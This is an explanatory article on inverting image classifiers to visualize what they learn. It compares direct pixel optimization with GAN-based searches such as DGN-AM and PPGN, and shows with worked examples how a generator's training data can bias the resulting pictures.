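# GAN-based and direct inversion of neural networks: image quality against bias from the generator's training data

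## What it means to invert a network

Inverting a neural network means computing an input that produces a chosen response inside it. When the network processes images, the input is a picture, and researchers compute such pictures to find out what the network has learned. Linden and Kindermann published on the inversion of multilayer networks as early as 1989. The idea spread after 2012, when large image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories such as "goose" or "volcano", became accurate enough that people wanted to know how they worked.

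There are two families of methods for inverting a network. Direct inversion adjusts the pixels of an image, or a fixed re-encoding of them, until the network under study (the target network) gives the wanted response. GAN-based inversion searches only among the images that a second network, the generator, can produce. The generator has already learned from a large collection of pictures, for example as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). GAN-based pictures usually look much more like photographs, but they can also contain material that comes from the picture collection and has nothing to do with the target network. This material is called generator bias.

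### Activations, class scores and gradients

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. CaffeNet, a classifier that appears in much of the older work on inversion, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each made up of many units, also called neurons. A unit typically computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, using weights learned in training, and then applies a simple operation, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image.

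The last layer has one unit for each category, and the unit's activation is the class score. CaffeNet has 1,000 of these units because it was trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The choice between score and probability matters for inversion, since the probability of "goose" can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore maximized the raw score, and report that images optimized for the probability were less visually prominent. In a later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) prefer the probability because an image with a high raw score for "hartebeest"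 is likely to score highly for "impala" too, and so may not show what is particular to either antelope.

Inversion borrows its machinery from training. During training, a procedure called backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For inversion the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation now computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the chosen activation, and this list of sensitivities is the gradient with respect to the image. One step of the search is

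new image = old image + (step size × gradient),

and the search repeats the step, often starting from random noise. (Climbing an activation is the same as descending its negative, so the literature speaks of gradient ascent and gradient descent for the same thing.) A few hundred steps are usually enough. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, ran about 300, which took a few minutes on an ordinary processor for the deepest layers.

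### Three inversion tasks

**Activation maximization** searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or feature. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it for deep networks in 2009. Another method is to search a large photo collection for the pictures that activate the neuron most, but these pictures are ambiguous. As Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey, if a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch caused the response. The collection may also lack the most informative image.

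**Class inversion** is the search for an image that the target network assigns to a chosen class. It amounts to activation maximization on a last-layer unit whose meaning the researcher already knows. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) describe the basic loop in *Plug-In Inversion*. It starts from a random image, measures how far the network's output is from the chosen label, and adjusts the image by gradient descent until the gap is small. This alone can give a recognizable picture for very shallow networks and small datasets, but not for modern deep networks.

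In **feature inversion**, a researcher feeds a particular photograph x₀ to the network, records the activations Φ(x₀) at some layer, and then uses only those activations to search for an image x that produces matching ones. The mismatch is usually measured as the squared distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x₀), divided by the squared length of Φ(x₀). Anything in the recovered image must come from the recorded activations or from the search's own assumptions. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) was the first to apply the method to modern classifiers. It found that the early layers keep nearly everything in the image, while the last layers keep a composition of parts that resembles the original but doesn't match it.

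A faster way to invert features is to train a second network, called a decoder, to map activations back to images in one pass. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) did this in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* and recovered colours and rough contours even from the final class probabilities. However, a decoder may return something like an average of all the images that fit the activations, and so hide how different those images are, a drawback Mahendran and Vedaldi raise in their 2015 paper.

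### Many images for one response

Very different images can produce the same network output. Take a network with a two-pixel input, a and b, whose score is a + b. The images (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−5, 7) all score 2, as do infinitely many others. Which of them gradient ascent reaches depends on the starting point, because the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere and each step raises both pixels equally. A step of (1, 1) leads from (0, 0) to (1, 1), from (1, −1) to (2, 0), and from (−6, 6) to (−5, 7).

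A real classifier reduces an image of 154,587 numbers to 1,000 class scores, so many different images can produce nearly the same scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi illustrated this in 2014 with five visibly different reconstructions from a single set of scores. For their 2015 paper, they tested whether such variety arose only because some searches got stuck in poor solutions. They inverted 24 photographs from 24 random starts each. Except under the strongest regularization, the different reconstructions of a photograph matched its features about equally well, with a standard deviation in the mismatch of about 0.02 or less. This variety is useful in feature inversion because it shows what information a layer discards. In a deep layer of one network, a monkey's eye came back about 20% larger than in the photograph, and some reconstructions contained several copies of the animal's parts.

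Most of the images that fit, however, do not look like anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried to produce recognizable pictures for each class. They instead got "fooling images", which a network classifies with near certainty but a person cannot recognize. Some are plain static. Evolutionary search, which repeats random mutation and selection, took fewer than 50 generations to produce meaningless pictures that a small handwritten-digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool by mutating individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had reached 99%. When the search used an encoding that favours regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the pixels also reached 99.99% confidence,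 and most of the resulting images were unrecognizable.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and in a space with so many dimensions, the region on the "lion" side of the boundary can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. The classifier is confident about images deep inside that region, whether or not they resemble lions. Its training doesn't involve estimating how probable the image itself is. Retraining with fooling images as an extra class cut median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7% on ImageNet, but 15 rounds of retraining made no difference on digits.

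The search therefore needs another reason to choose one image over another. A **prior** is any assumption about which images are plausible. It may be learned from a collection of pictures or written by hand as a regularizer, a penalty on, for example, abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. One argument for using a prior is that classifiers receive only natural images in normal use, and Mahendran and Vedaldi call them essentially "unspecified" outside that domain. In their small study, 13 people compared reconstructions made with no, weak and strong regularization, and at least a little was always preferable for understanding the picture. The argument against is that the fooling images are real behaviour of the network, so a prior that excludes them makes the picture easier to read but removes some of the evidence of how the network behaves.

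### GANs and vision transformers

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method of training that gives GAN-based inversion its name. A GAN has two networks. The generator, G, takes a **code**, a vector of numbers z drawn at random, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training collection and not from the generator. Training alternates between them: D's weights change so that it tells the two sources apart better, then G's weights change so that D makes more mistakes. In symbols, D maximizes and G minimizes

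E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a training image and E stands for an average. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that, with unlimited capacity, the contest between generator and discriminator has one solution, at which the generator's images follow exactly the same distribution as the training images and the discriminator gives every image a probability of 1/2 of being real. In practice, generators fall short of this, for example when many codes collapse onto the same image and the generator loses variety. This matters for inversion because even an ideal generator reproduces its training collection's over-representations and omissions, and the **range** of an actual generator, the set of all images it can produce from permitted codes, may be narrower still.

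GAN-based inversion puts a trained generator in front of the target network, holds the weights of both fixed, and runs gradient ascent on the generator's input code. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, did this with a generator trained partly by the GAN method. The search can therefore find only images that the generator can produce.

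Most of the work described so far concerns convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many newer target networks are vision transformers, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a **token**. The network then adds a **position embedding** to each token, a learned vector that marks where in the image the patch came from. It also puts a **class token**, which corresponds to no patch, at the front of the sequence. In every layer, an operation called self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others, and at the end the network computes the class scores from the class token alone. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all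 of the two-dimensional layout of an image from data, whereas a convolutional network has it built into every layer.

GAN-based inversion is easy to confuse with two other lines of research that have similar names. "GAN inversion" inverts the generator itself. Given a photograph, it searches for the code from which the generator reproduces it, commonly so that the photograph can be edited by changing the code. This need not involve a classifier. "Gradient inversion" is an attack on privacy. In some arrangements, several parties train a network together by sending each other weight updates instead of their private images. An attacker who intercepts an update searches for images that would have produced it. The attacker may use a GAN as a prior, but the aim is to recover someone's actual training images by matching the weight update.

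### Realism and faithfulness

Two standards apply to the image an inversion produces. **Realism** is how much it looks like a natural image, and **faithfulness** is how much of its content is due to what the target network computes. People can judge only realism by looking at the image.

Static that a network labels "lion" with 99% confidence is unrealistic, but it shows something true about the network, though not with perfect fidelity. In the two-pixel example, a search that ends at (−5, 7) has correctly found a score of 2, but the large difference between the pixels comes from the starting point. The opposite failure, a realistic image that misrepresents the network, is harder to notice. Suppose that a generator learned from pictures whose second pixel was always black, so it can only produce images of the form (a, 0). The search returns (2, 0), which is typical of those pictures, and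 a viewer may conclude that the network ignores the second pixel. In fact, the score depends equally on both pixels, and the zero comes from generator bias.

The same ambiguity arises with real pictures. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that if an image synthesized for a "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. That holds as long as nothing else in the method favours grass. But a generator trained on photographs can add grass regardless of the neuron, because lawn mowers in photographs mostly stand on lawns. Hand-written priors carry a milder version of this risk. Ghiasi and colleagues show images made with a method that rewards natural image statistics, in which the colours and textures look right but the object does not clearly belong to the target class.

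An image can activate a neuron strongly and still be full of things that don't affect it. While tuning their method, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a neuron fired and how recognizable its image was, and they chose their settings by image quality.

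## Searching the codes of a pretrained generator

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues introduced Deep Generator Network Activation Maximization (DGN-AM), which became the template for later GAN-based inversion. Its generator takes a code of 4,096 numbers, and the target network is usually CaffeNet.

### The search loop

The search starts from a random code y and repeats these steps:

1. The generator G turns the code into an image, G(y).
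2. The target network processes the image, which gives the activation Φₕ(G(y)) of the chosen neuron h.
3. Backpropagation through the target network gives the gradient with respect to the image.
4. Backpropagation continues through the generator and computes how a small change in each code entry would alter the activation.
5. The search moves the code slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

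When the loop ends, G(y) is the picture. Direct inversion also goes through steps 2 and 3, but then changes the pixels themselves.

The full objective is to maximize

Φₕ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the length of the code and λ = 0.005. The penalty discourages extreme codes. The search needs some such limit because the generator learned only from codes that CaffeNet computes for real photographs, and nothing in its training specifies how likely any other code is.

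The second limit clips each code entry to between 0 and 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding CaffeNet unit's activation across ImageNet's validation photographs. For a unit with σ = 2, an entry of 9 becomes 6 and an entry of −1 becomes 0. The lower limit is 0 because the units' layer replaces negative values with zero. Nguyen and colleagues, who added this limit, report that it improved the images substantially, although it applies to each entry separately and doesn't account for which combinations of entries occur in photographs.

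### Training the generator

The generator came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. It is a decoder that learned to recover each ImageNet photograph x from the activations y of one layer of CaffeNet (a minor variant of the network AlexNet). Their 2015 decoder had minimized pixel error alone, which blurred its images. The new one minimized a weighted sum of three losses:

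- The **pixel loss**, ‖G(y) − x‖², compares the output with the photograph pixel by pixel.
- The **feature loss**, ‖C(G(y)) − C(x)‖², compares the activations that the two images cause in a fixed network C. For DGN-AM's generator, C was CaffeNet up to its last convolutional layer.
- The **adversarial loss**, −log D(G(y)), is small when a discriminator D takes the output for a real photograph.

Pixel loss produces blur because it favours an average over all the positions a detail could have had. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's example of black and white stripes, a plain grey image is half as far from the original, in Euclidean distance, as the same stripes shifted by one stripe width. The feature loss changes little under small shifts but still depends on edges and textures. It cannot work alone because many unnatural images cause the same activations as a natural one. The adversarial loss is meant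 to exclude those images.

Dosovitskiy and Brox removed each loss in turn while inverting fc6, CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, in which every unit receives input from the whole image. Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy. Without the pixel loss, they were good apart from artifacts at the borders, but training was less stable. Without the feature loss, they were sharp but showed different objects from those in the photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly fitted the blurred guess was enough. This happened even though the generator received the photograph's own activations.

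They also measured the error of reconstructions from fc6, both in pixels and in the activations that the reconstructions produce. An error of 100% means that the reconstruction is no closer to the original than another test photograph picked at random.

| Method | Pixel error | Activation error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
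| Decoder, all three losses | 55% | 48% |

Direct inversion matched the activations far better than either decoder, though its images from this layer did not look much like photographs. The decoder with all three losses gave the most realistic images, but feeding one of them back into the network produced activations very different from the code that generated it. A DGN-AM code therefore does not reliably describe what the target network detects in the generated image. The activation that DGN-AM maximizes does not have this problem, because the target network computes it from the image itself.

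### Which layer should supply the code?

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained to invert layers 3, 5, 6 and 7 of CaffeNet. Codes from the convolutional layers 3 and 5 typically produced pictures full of repeated fragments, while those from the fully connected layers 6 and 7 produced much more coherent objects. Layer 6 gave the best pictures.

Earlier layers do better in feature inversion, but there the code comes from a photograph, so its entries already fit together. DGN-AM has to build a code from scratch. Each entry of a convolutional code describes a small area, and the search adjusts it without information about the whole picture, such as whether it should contain one robin or four. An entry of an fc6 code can affect the number, size and position of objects across the image. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to search because they contain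 many more numbers. Both explanations are hypotheses, and both may be true.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why direct inversion tends to produce scattered pieces. A search that changes pixels independently can raise the "bell pepper" score more easily by adding another patch of shiny green skin than by assembling one whole pepper.

Training a new generator for every target network takes a lot of computation, so the 2016 experiments also reused the CaffeNet generator on other networks. It worked well for a network of nearly the same design that classified 205 kinds of places. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which are deeper and designed differently, and worst for ResNet-50, whose design is furthest from CaffeNet's. The cause could be the mismatch with the generator or the difficulty of passing gradients through more layers.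 Less clear pictures did not mean that a network had learned less clear features, since ResNet-50 was more accurate than GoogLeNet. The method also rendered human and animal faces poorly.

The pictures still led to discoveries that the researchers could check on photographs. The survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches with no birds. When the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The 2016 paper examined more generally whether such pictures reflect the network or the generator, using control experiments with networks trained on deliberately altered images.

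### Why the pictures contain so little static

Direct inversion without a prior tends to produce static. DGN-AM starts from the same image gradient but tends not to produce static, because it passes the gradient back through the generator.

Let g be the gradient with respect to the image, and let J be the generator's Jacobian, a table with one row for each number in the image and one column for each code entry. A column shows how the whole image changes when that code entry rises slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

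Jᵀg,

where Jᵀ, the transpose, is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Each entry of Jᵀg measures how well one column of J agrees with g. If the search then takes a small step of size η along Jᵀg, the image changes by approximately

η J Jᵀ g.

This is always a combination of J's columns, which are changes the generator can make. Any part of g perpendicular to all the columns has no effect.

The earlier two-pixel network, whose score is a + b, can be paired with a generator that only produces images of the form (a, 0). The image gradient is (1, 1), and the generator's Jacobian J has the single column (1, 0). The gradient with respect to the code is therefore 1, and the image moves along (1, 0), without the second pixel's share of the gradient. In DGN-AM, J has 4,096 columns, so from any image the search can move in at most 4,096 independent directions out of CaffeNet's 154,587. Each step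 leaves out static that the generator cannot produce.

The generator also influences the search among images that it can produce. Suppose that it turns the code (s, t) into the image (3s, t), which covers every possible two-pixel image. An image gradient of (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) in the code, and a step in that direction moves the image along (9, 1). The search favours the first pixel only because the generator is more sensitive there. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, therefore call J Jᵀ, where J is the generator's Jacobian, an "unnormalized" projector. An exact projection would preserve the gradient's original strength in the directions the generator can follow.

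Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient a generator can follow, in a study of privacy attacks that use the same kind of GAN search to recover faces from face classifiers. Their score is the cosine of the angle between g and its exact projection onto the span of J's columns. It is 1 if the generator can follow the gradient fully and 0 if it cannot at all. Even a random direction scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of code entries and d is the number of image values.

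One set of searches used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN with a 100-number code, and another used StyleGAN, a later and more realistic face generator with a 512-number code. A random direction scores about 0.090 with DCGAN and about 0.058 with StyleGAN. The target network's gradients scored only slightly higher in both cases, and their scores stayed low throughout the search while the classifier's confidence in the chosen person rose. The square of the score is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that the exact projection keeps, so a score of 0.1 means that the projection discards 99% of the squared length.

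Peng and colleagues regard the discarded part of the gradient as noise and describe the generator as a denoiser. This is supported by their finding that scores rose when they averaged the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of each image, made by adding random noise or by small crops, flips and rotations. Some of what the generator discards therefore differs haphazardly between nearly identical images. But the gradient also shows exactly which small changes would raise the activation, so some of the discarded part may be real behaviour of the network, as fooling images are.

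Training can raise these low scores. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues used a separately trained image decoder to estimate the directions of natural variation around real photographs. A random direction would score about 0.14 on this measure, and an ordinary face classifier scored 0.175. After further training that rewarded alignment with these directions, the classifier scored 0.339, while its test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.8%. Two networks that classify almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much of their gradient a generator can use.

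### More variety: Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM's pictures for a given class looked much alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all were close-ups of a single plant against a green background, even from different random starts. They resembled the training photographs that activate the neuron most, and not the full variety of photographs in the class. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, set out to increase this variety. Their method, PPGN, does not look for one best image but draws many images x for a class c with probability proportional to

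p(x) × p(c | x),

where p(x) is how plausible the image is and p(c | x) is the target network's probability for the class. In practice the method moves through codes, as DGN-AM does, and each update is

new y = y + ε₁(R(y) − y) + ε₂ ∂ log p(c | G(y))/∂y + random noise of standard deviation ε₃.

The ε₂ term raises the probability of the class. The noise helps keep the search from settling on one picture. The ε₁ term is a learned prior based on R, a denoising autoencoder trained to restore codes after random noise is added to them. Its output tends to be more typical than its input, so R(y) − y points from the current code towards more plausible ones. This difference, divided by the variance of the noise used in training, approximates the gradient of log p(y).

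Earlier methods are special cases of the same formula. A search over pixels with ε₁ and ε₃ both set to zero has no prior or noise, and it leads to fooling images. DGN-AM also has no noise, and it uses a simple pull towards the all-zero code instead of the learned prior.

When Nguyen and colleagues applied a learned prior directly to pixels, it modelled images poorly and the search moved slowly. Using a seven-layer autoencoder trained on fc6 codes as the prior gave pictures much like DGN-AM's. The successful versions built R from the generator, which turns a code into an image, and CaffeNet, which turns the image back into a code. The version with the best pictures used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. With so little noise, the gain over DGN-AM came mainly from the learned prior. The prior had to stay weak because a large ε₁ pulled the pictures away from the class and towards generic images.

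At the time, PPGN produced unusually realistic images at 227 by 227 pixels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers judged by eye that these images were more varied than DGN-AM's. To show this variety, they ran 10 searches of 200 steps each, discarded images with a class probability below 0.97, and arranged 400 of the rest in a grid.

Varied images help interpretation most with hidden neurons, whose meaning is not known in advance. One neuron in a CaffeNet-type network had been described as a face detector. PPGN's images for it included human and dog faces, but also house windows and a patch of flesh colour below something like green hair. A single picture of a face would have suggested that the neuron responded to a narrower range of things.

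The generator still limited what the method could show. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network, the images for "people" and "giraffe" were poor, and neither is a category in the generator's training set. Some searches produced unrecognizable images with high-scoring captions, so the learned prior did not fully prevent fooling images.

### More realism: a StyleGAN2 search for face features

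Later GANs could produce much more convincing images, especially of a single kind of object. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020), Szabó, Katona and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a generator of photorealistic faces, to visualize channels in the last convolutional layer of a classifier. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter at different positions. The classifier had been trained on ImageNet and then retrained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each.

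StyleGAN2 produces its image from an intermediate code w, and the search maximizes

F(G(w)) − λ‖w − ŵ‖²,

where F is the channel's average activation after the program has shrunk the image to the classifier's input size, and ŵ is the average intermediate code. The search starts at ŵ, and the penalty keeps it nearby. DGN-AM's penalty pulls the code towards zero, but this one pulls it towards a typical face. With a small λ the faces became caricatures, with exaggerated features and unusual shapes. A large λ gives more ordinary faces that activate the channel less, so here one number sets the balance between realism and activation.

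Most of the results passed for photographs of real people, which neither DGN-AM nor PPGN could achieve for faces. But every picture had to be a face, even if the channel responded to something else. The pictures also gave little idea of the variety of images that could activate the channel, because repeated runs produced similar faces. All runs began at ŵ and differed only in small random inputs inside StyleGAN2.

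Szabó and colleagues compared these faces with images of the same channels from Lucid, a software framework for direct inversion. The two sets often shared distinctive facial features, and some pairs even seemed to show the same nonexistent person. Because the two methods have such different priors, this agreement is some evidence that the shared features come from the classifier. The comparison also exposed apparent artifacts. In some cases, the person's gender stayed the same over many StyleGAN2 runs but seemed to be a product of the search, so repeating a search with the same generator cannot rule out generator bias.

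A further experiment damaged one channel by reversing the sign of its largest weights, up to 39 of them. Most of the reversals barely changed the picture, but a few changed it a lot. Eventually the search could no longer move away from ŵ and returned roughly the average face, which looks realistic but contains almost no information about the channel.

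## How the generator's training data enters the picture

When Szabó and colleagues damaged a channel until it no longer guided the search, StyleGAN2 still returned a photorealistic face, and everything in that face came from the generator. Most pictures mix what the target network responds to with what the generator adds. Three different errors can bring generator bias into the mixture:

- **Range error:** the generator cannot produce the image that the target network scores highest, so the search returns the best image within the generator's range.
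- **Weighting error:** the generator can produce that image, but its prior makes the image so improbable that the search settles on a more typical one.
- **Filling-in error:** some detail has no effect on the network's score, so the generator supplies whatever usually accompanied the rest of the picture in its training collection.

Suppose a search for a "lawn mower" neuron returns a mower on grass. The neuron may respond most strongly to a mower on bare concrete, which the generator either cannot produce (range error) or assigns a very low probability (weighting error). Or the ground may have no effect on the neuron, and the grass appears only because photographs of mowers usually contain it (filling-in error). The picture is the same in every case, but the grass lowers the activation if there is a range or weighting error and makes no difference if there is a filling-in error.

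### A formula for combining prior and score

One formula covers much of the work on learned priors:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)).

Here p(x) is the prior probability of an image x, s(x) is the target network's score for it, and β sets how much the score counts. q(x) is the probability that the method produces x, and ∝ means "proportional to". If β is 0, the method draws images from the prior alone. As β grows, high-scoring images become more common.

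For example, let β = 1 and compare two images whose scores differ by 2. The score difference multiplies the higher-scoring image's probability relative to the other by e², or about 7.4. If that image is 100 times less probable than the other under the prior, it is still about 13.5 times less probable under q.

PPGN is the special case in which β = 1 and the score is the logarithm of the class probability. The formula then becomes p(x) × p(c | x), the distribution PPGN is meant to sample from. A method that returns a single image instead searches for a peak, roughly the image with the highest log p(x) + β s(x), though GAN-based methods usually apply the prior to the code rather than the image.

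The exponential form has a justification, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out. They require the images to reach a certain average score and, subject to that, to stay as close to the prior as possible. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. Introducing a multiplier β for the score requirement and setting the derivative to zero gives

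log(q(x)/p(x)) = β s(x) + constant,

which is the formula above. A higher required average means a larger β. Zhou and colleagues then draw images from this distribution with a diffusion model.

One alternative is a cutoff, which keeps only images that score above a threshold, in the proportions they had under the prior. Searching a photo collection for strongly activating pictures works much like this. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average score, the exponential formula stays at least as close to the prior as the cutoff does. In a two-dimensional test with a required average of 7, they measured each method's distance from the prior as the largest difference between the probabilities that the method's distribution and the prior give to any set of images. The distance was 0.62 for the cutoff and 0.51 for the formula. The cutoff also tends to select images that score barely above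 the threshold, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean strong activation, a narrower meaning than it has here. A distribution can satisfy their criterion and still mislead a viewer about what the network responds to. In the formula, q(x)/p(x) depends on the image only through its score, so two images with equal scores have the same relative probabilities as under the prior. A distribution that stays as close as possible to the prior therefore takes from it everything that the score does not determine, which is how filling-in errors arise.

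### The Gaussian case

The effect of the prior is easy to calculate if the prior is Gaussian and the score is linear. Let each pixel value be the difference from the average brightness, so that negative values are darker than average and the prior has mean zero. Let Σ be the prior's covariance, a table that lists how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. If the score is s(x) = w·x, then

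log q(x) = −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x + β w·x + constant.

Completing the square turns this into

log q(x) = −½ (x − βΣw)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − βΣw) + a different constant.

So q is also Gaussian. It has the same covariance as the prior, and its mean, which is also its most probable image, is

**βΣw.**

The vector w is the gradient of the score, and direct inversion without a prior would move along it. Multiplying w by Σ turns it towards the directions in which the training images vary most.

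This is closely related to the search step described earlier, which moves the image by η J Jᵀ g. For a linear generator x = Jz with standard Gaussian codes z, J Jᵀ is exactly the covariance of the images. Real generators and classifiers are not linear, so the two examples below show the kinds of error that occur, but not their typical size.

### A picture that brightens the wrong pixel

Take a network with two input pixels, a and b, and the score

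s = 2a − b.

Brightening a raises the score and brightening b lowers it, so w = (2, −1). Suppose that in the training images the two pixels mostly brighten and darken together. The prior then has variance 1 along the direction (1, 1) and a smaller variance, ε, along (1, −1), which gives

Σ = ½ × [1 + ε, 1 − ε; 1 − ε, 1 + ε],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. With β = 1, the mean picture is

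Σw = ½ (1 + 3ε, 1 − 3ε).

| Variance ε along (1, −1) | Mean picture (a, b) | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 |
| 1/3 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 0.1 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.95 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

When ε is 1, the prior favours no direction and the picture shows the network's weights correctly. When ε is 1/3, pixel b stays at its average, and a viewer would conclude that the network does not use it. When ε is below 1/3, the picture brightens b even though this lowers the score.

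The row for ε = 0.1 shows a weighting error, because this prior allows every two-pixel image, including (2, −1). The row for ε = 0 shows a range error, because the generator can only produce images with a = b. The two errors lead to similar pictures, and a reader can't tell from the picture alone which one occurred.

Demanding a stronger response does not correct the picture, because β changes the length of βΣw but not its direction. With ε = 0, reaching an average score of 5 requires β = 10. The mean picture is then (5, 5), and the misleading pixel b is ten times as bright as at β = 1. The unrestricted picture reached the same score at (2, −1), with b darker than average.

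### A picture that shows what the network ignores

Now let the score be

s = 2a,

so that w = (2, 0) and the network ignores b completely. Both pixels have variance 1 under the prior, and their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for two neighbouring parts of the same object. With β = 1, the mean picture is

Σw = (1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0, 0.9 × 2 + 1 × 0) = (2, 1.8).

Pixel b is almost as bright as pixel a because the score raised a to 2 and the prior set b to the value that usually goes with a = 2. If the correlation were −0.9, the picture would be (2, −1.8), and its score would still be 4.

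The picture (2, 1.8) does score highly, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network detects brightness in b. Drawing more pictures doesn't prevent this mistake, because b is brighter than average in about 96% of draws from q. This may be why the gender of a StyleGAN2 face could stay the same over repeated runs and still be an artifact.

Editing the picture can show whether b matters. Here, darkening b leaves the score at 4, whereas in the previous example with ε = 0, darkening b from 0.5 to −0.5 raises the score from 0.5 to 1.5. But in a real photograph, it is hard to change one detail without introducing something else that affects the network. In their 2016 controls, Nguyen and colleagues instead change what the target network has learned.

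### What generators leave out

Range errors matter in practice only if real generators have large gaps. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for such gaps by comparing generated scenes with the photographs used for training. A segmentation network labelled every pixel in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs with one of 336 object classes, such as "bed" or "curtain". They summarized the difference between the two sets as

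‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where μ is the list of average pixel counts for the object classes, C is the covariance of those counts, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. The distance is 0 if the two sets have the same averages and covariances.

| Images compared with bedroom photographs | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, the oldest of the three GANs | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
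| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another random sample of the photographs | 5.57 |

StyleGAN's images were much closer to the photographs than those of the older GANs, but they were still about four times as far from the photographs as chance differences between samples would produce. StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences.

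These counts depend on the segmentation network, which might fail to recognize a badly drawn person, so Bau and colleagues also tried to reproduce individual photographs with the generator. The generator omitted some objects entirely, rather than distorting or blurring them, and drew the scene as if they had never been there. The reproduction of one church photograph lacked a large human figure, and another lacked the parallel lines of a fence. An image produced by inversion can therefore lack the thing that a neuron responds to, with no visible sign that it is missing.

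A reconstruction can fail because the search missed the right code, even if the generator is able to produce the photograph. Gradient descent on the code of the 15-layer Progressive GAN could not accurately recover even images that the same generator had produced. Bau and colleagues therefore searched for the activations of an intermediate layer and used only the later layers to turn them into an image. The full generator also passes every image through those later layers, so it cannot produce any image that they cannot.

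This easier search recovered the generator's own images with more than 99% accuracy, so large errors on real photographs are probably due to the generator. However, the search may still have missed the best match for some photographs. It also penalized activations far from those an ordinary code produces, which excluded some images that the later layers might have been able to generate.

Search difficulty also affects GAN-based inversion. Methods such as DGN-AM also run gradient ascent on a code, so an image may lack content that the generator could produce because the search did not reach it. Raising a single activation is easier than matching an entire photograph, though, so failures to match photographs do not show how often this happens in GAN-based inversion.

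When Bau and colleagues gave the bedroom generator photographs of other indoor scenes, it redrew some of them as bedrooms. A dining table with a white tablecloth came out looking like a bed with a white sheet. The same generator could easily make a neuron that responds to white tablecloths look like a bed detector.

Knowing the training collection is not enough to predict such gaps. The church generator omitted people, even though they are more common in its training photographs than some objects it did draw, such as fountains. Bau and colleagues do not determine why.

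### Extending the range to every image

One solution to a limited range is a generator that can produce any image. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (Asim, Ahmed and Hand, 2019) compared a GAN with Glow, an invertible network. Glow's code has as many numbers as the image, and every image corresponds to exactly one code. Glow therefore has no **representation error**, the gap between the desired image and the closest one the generator can produce.

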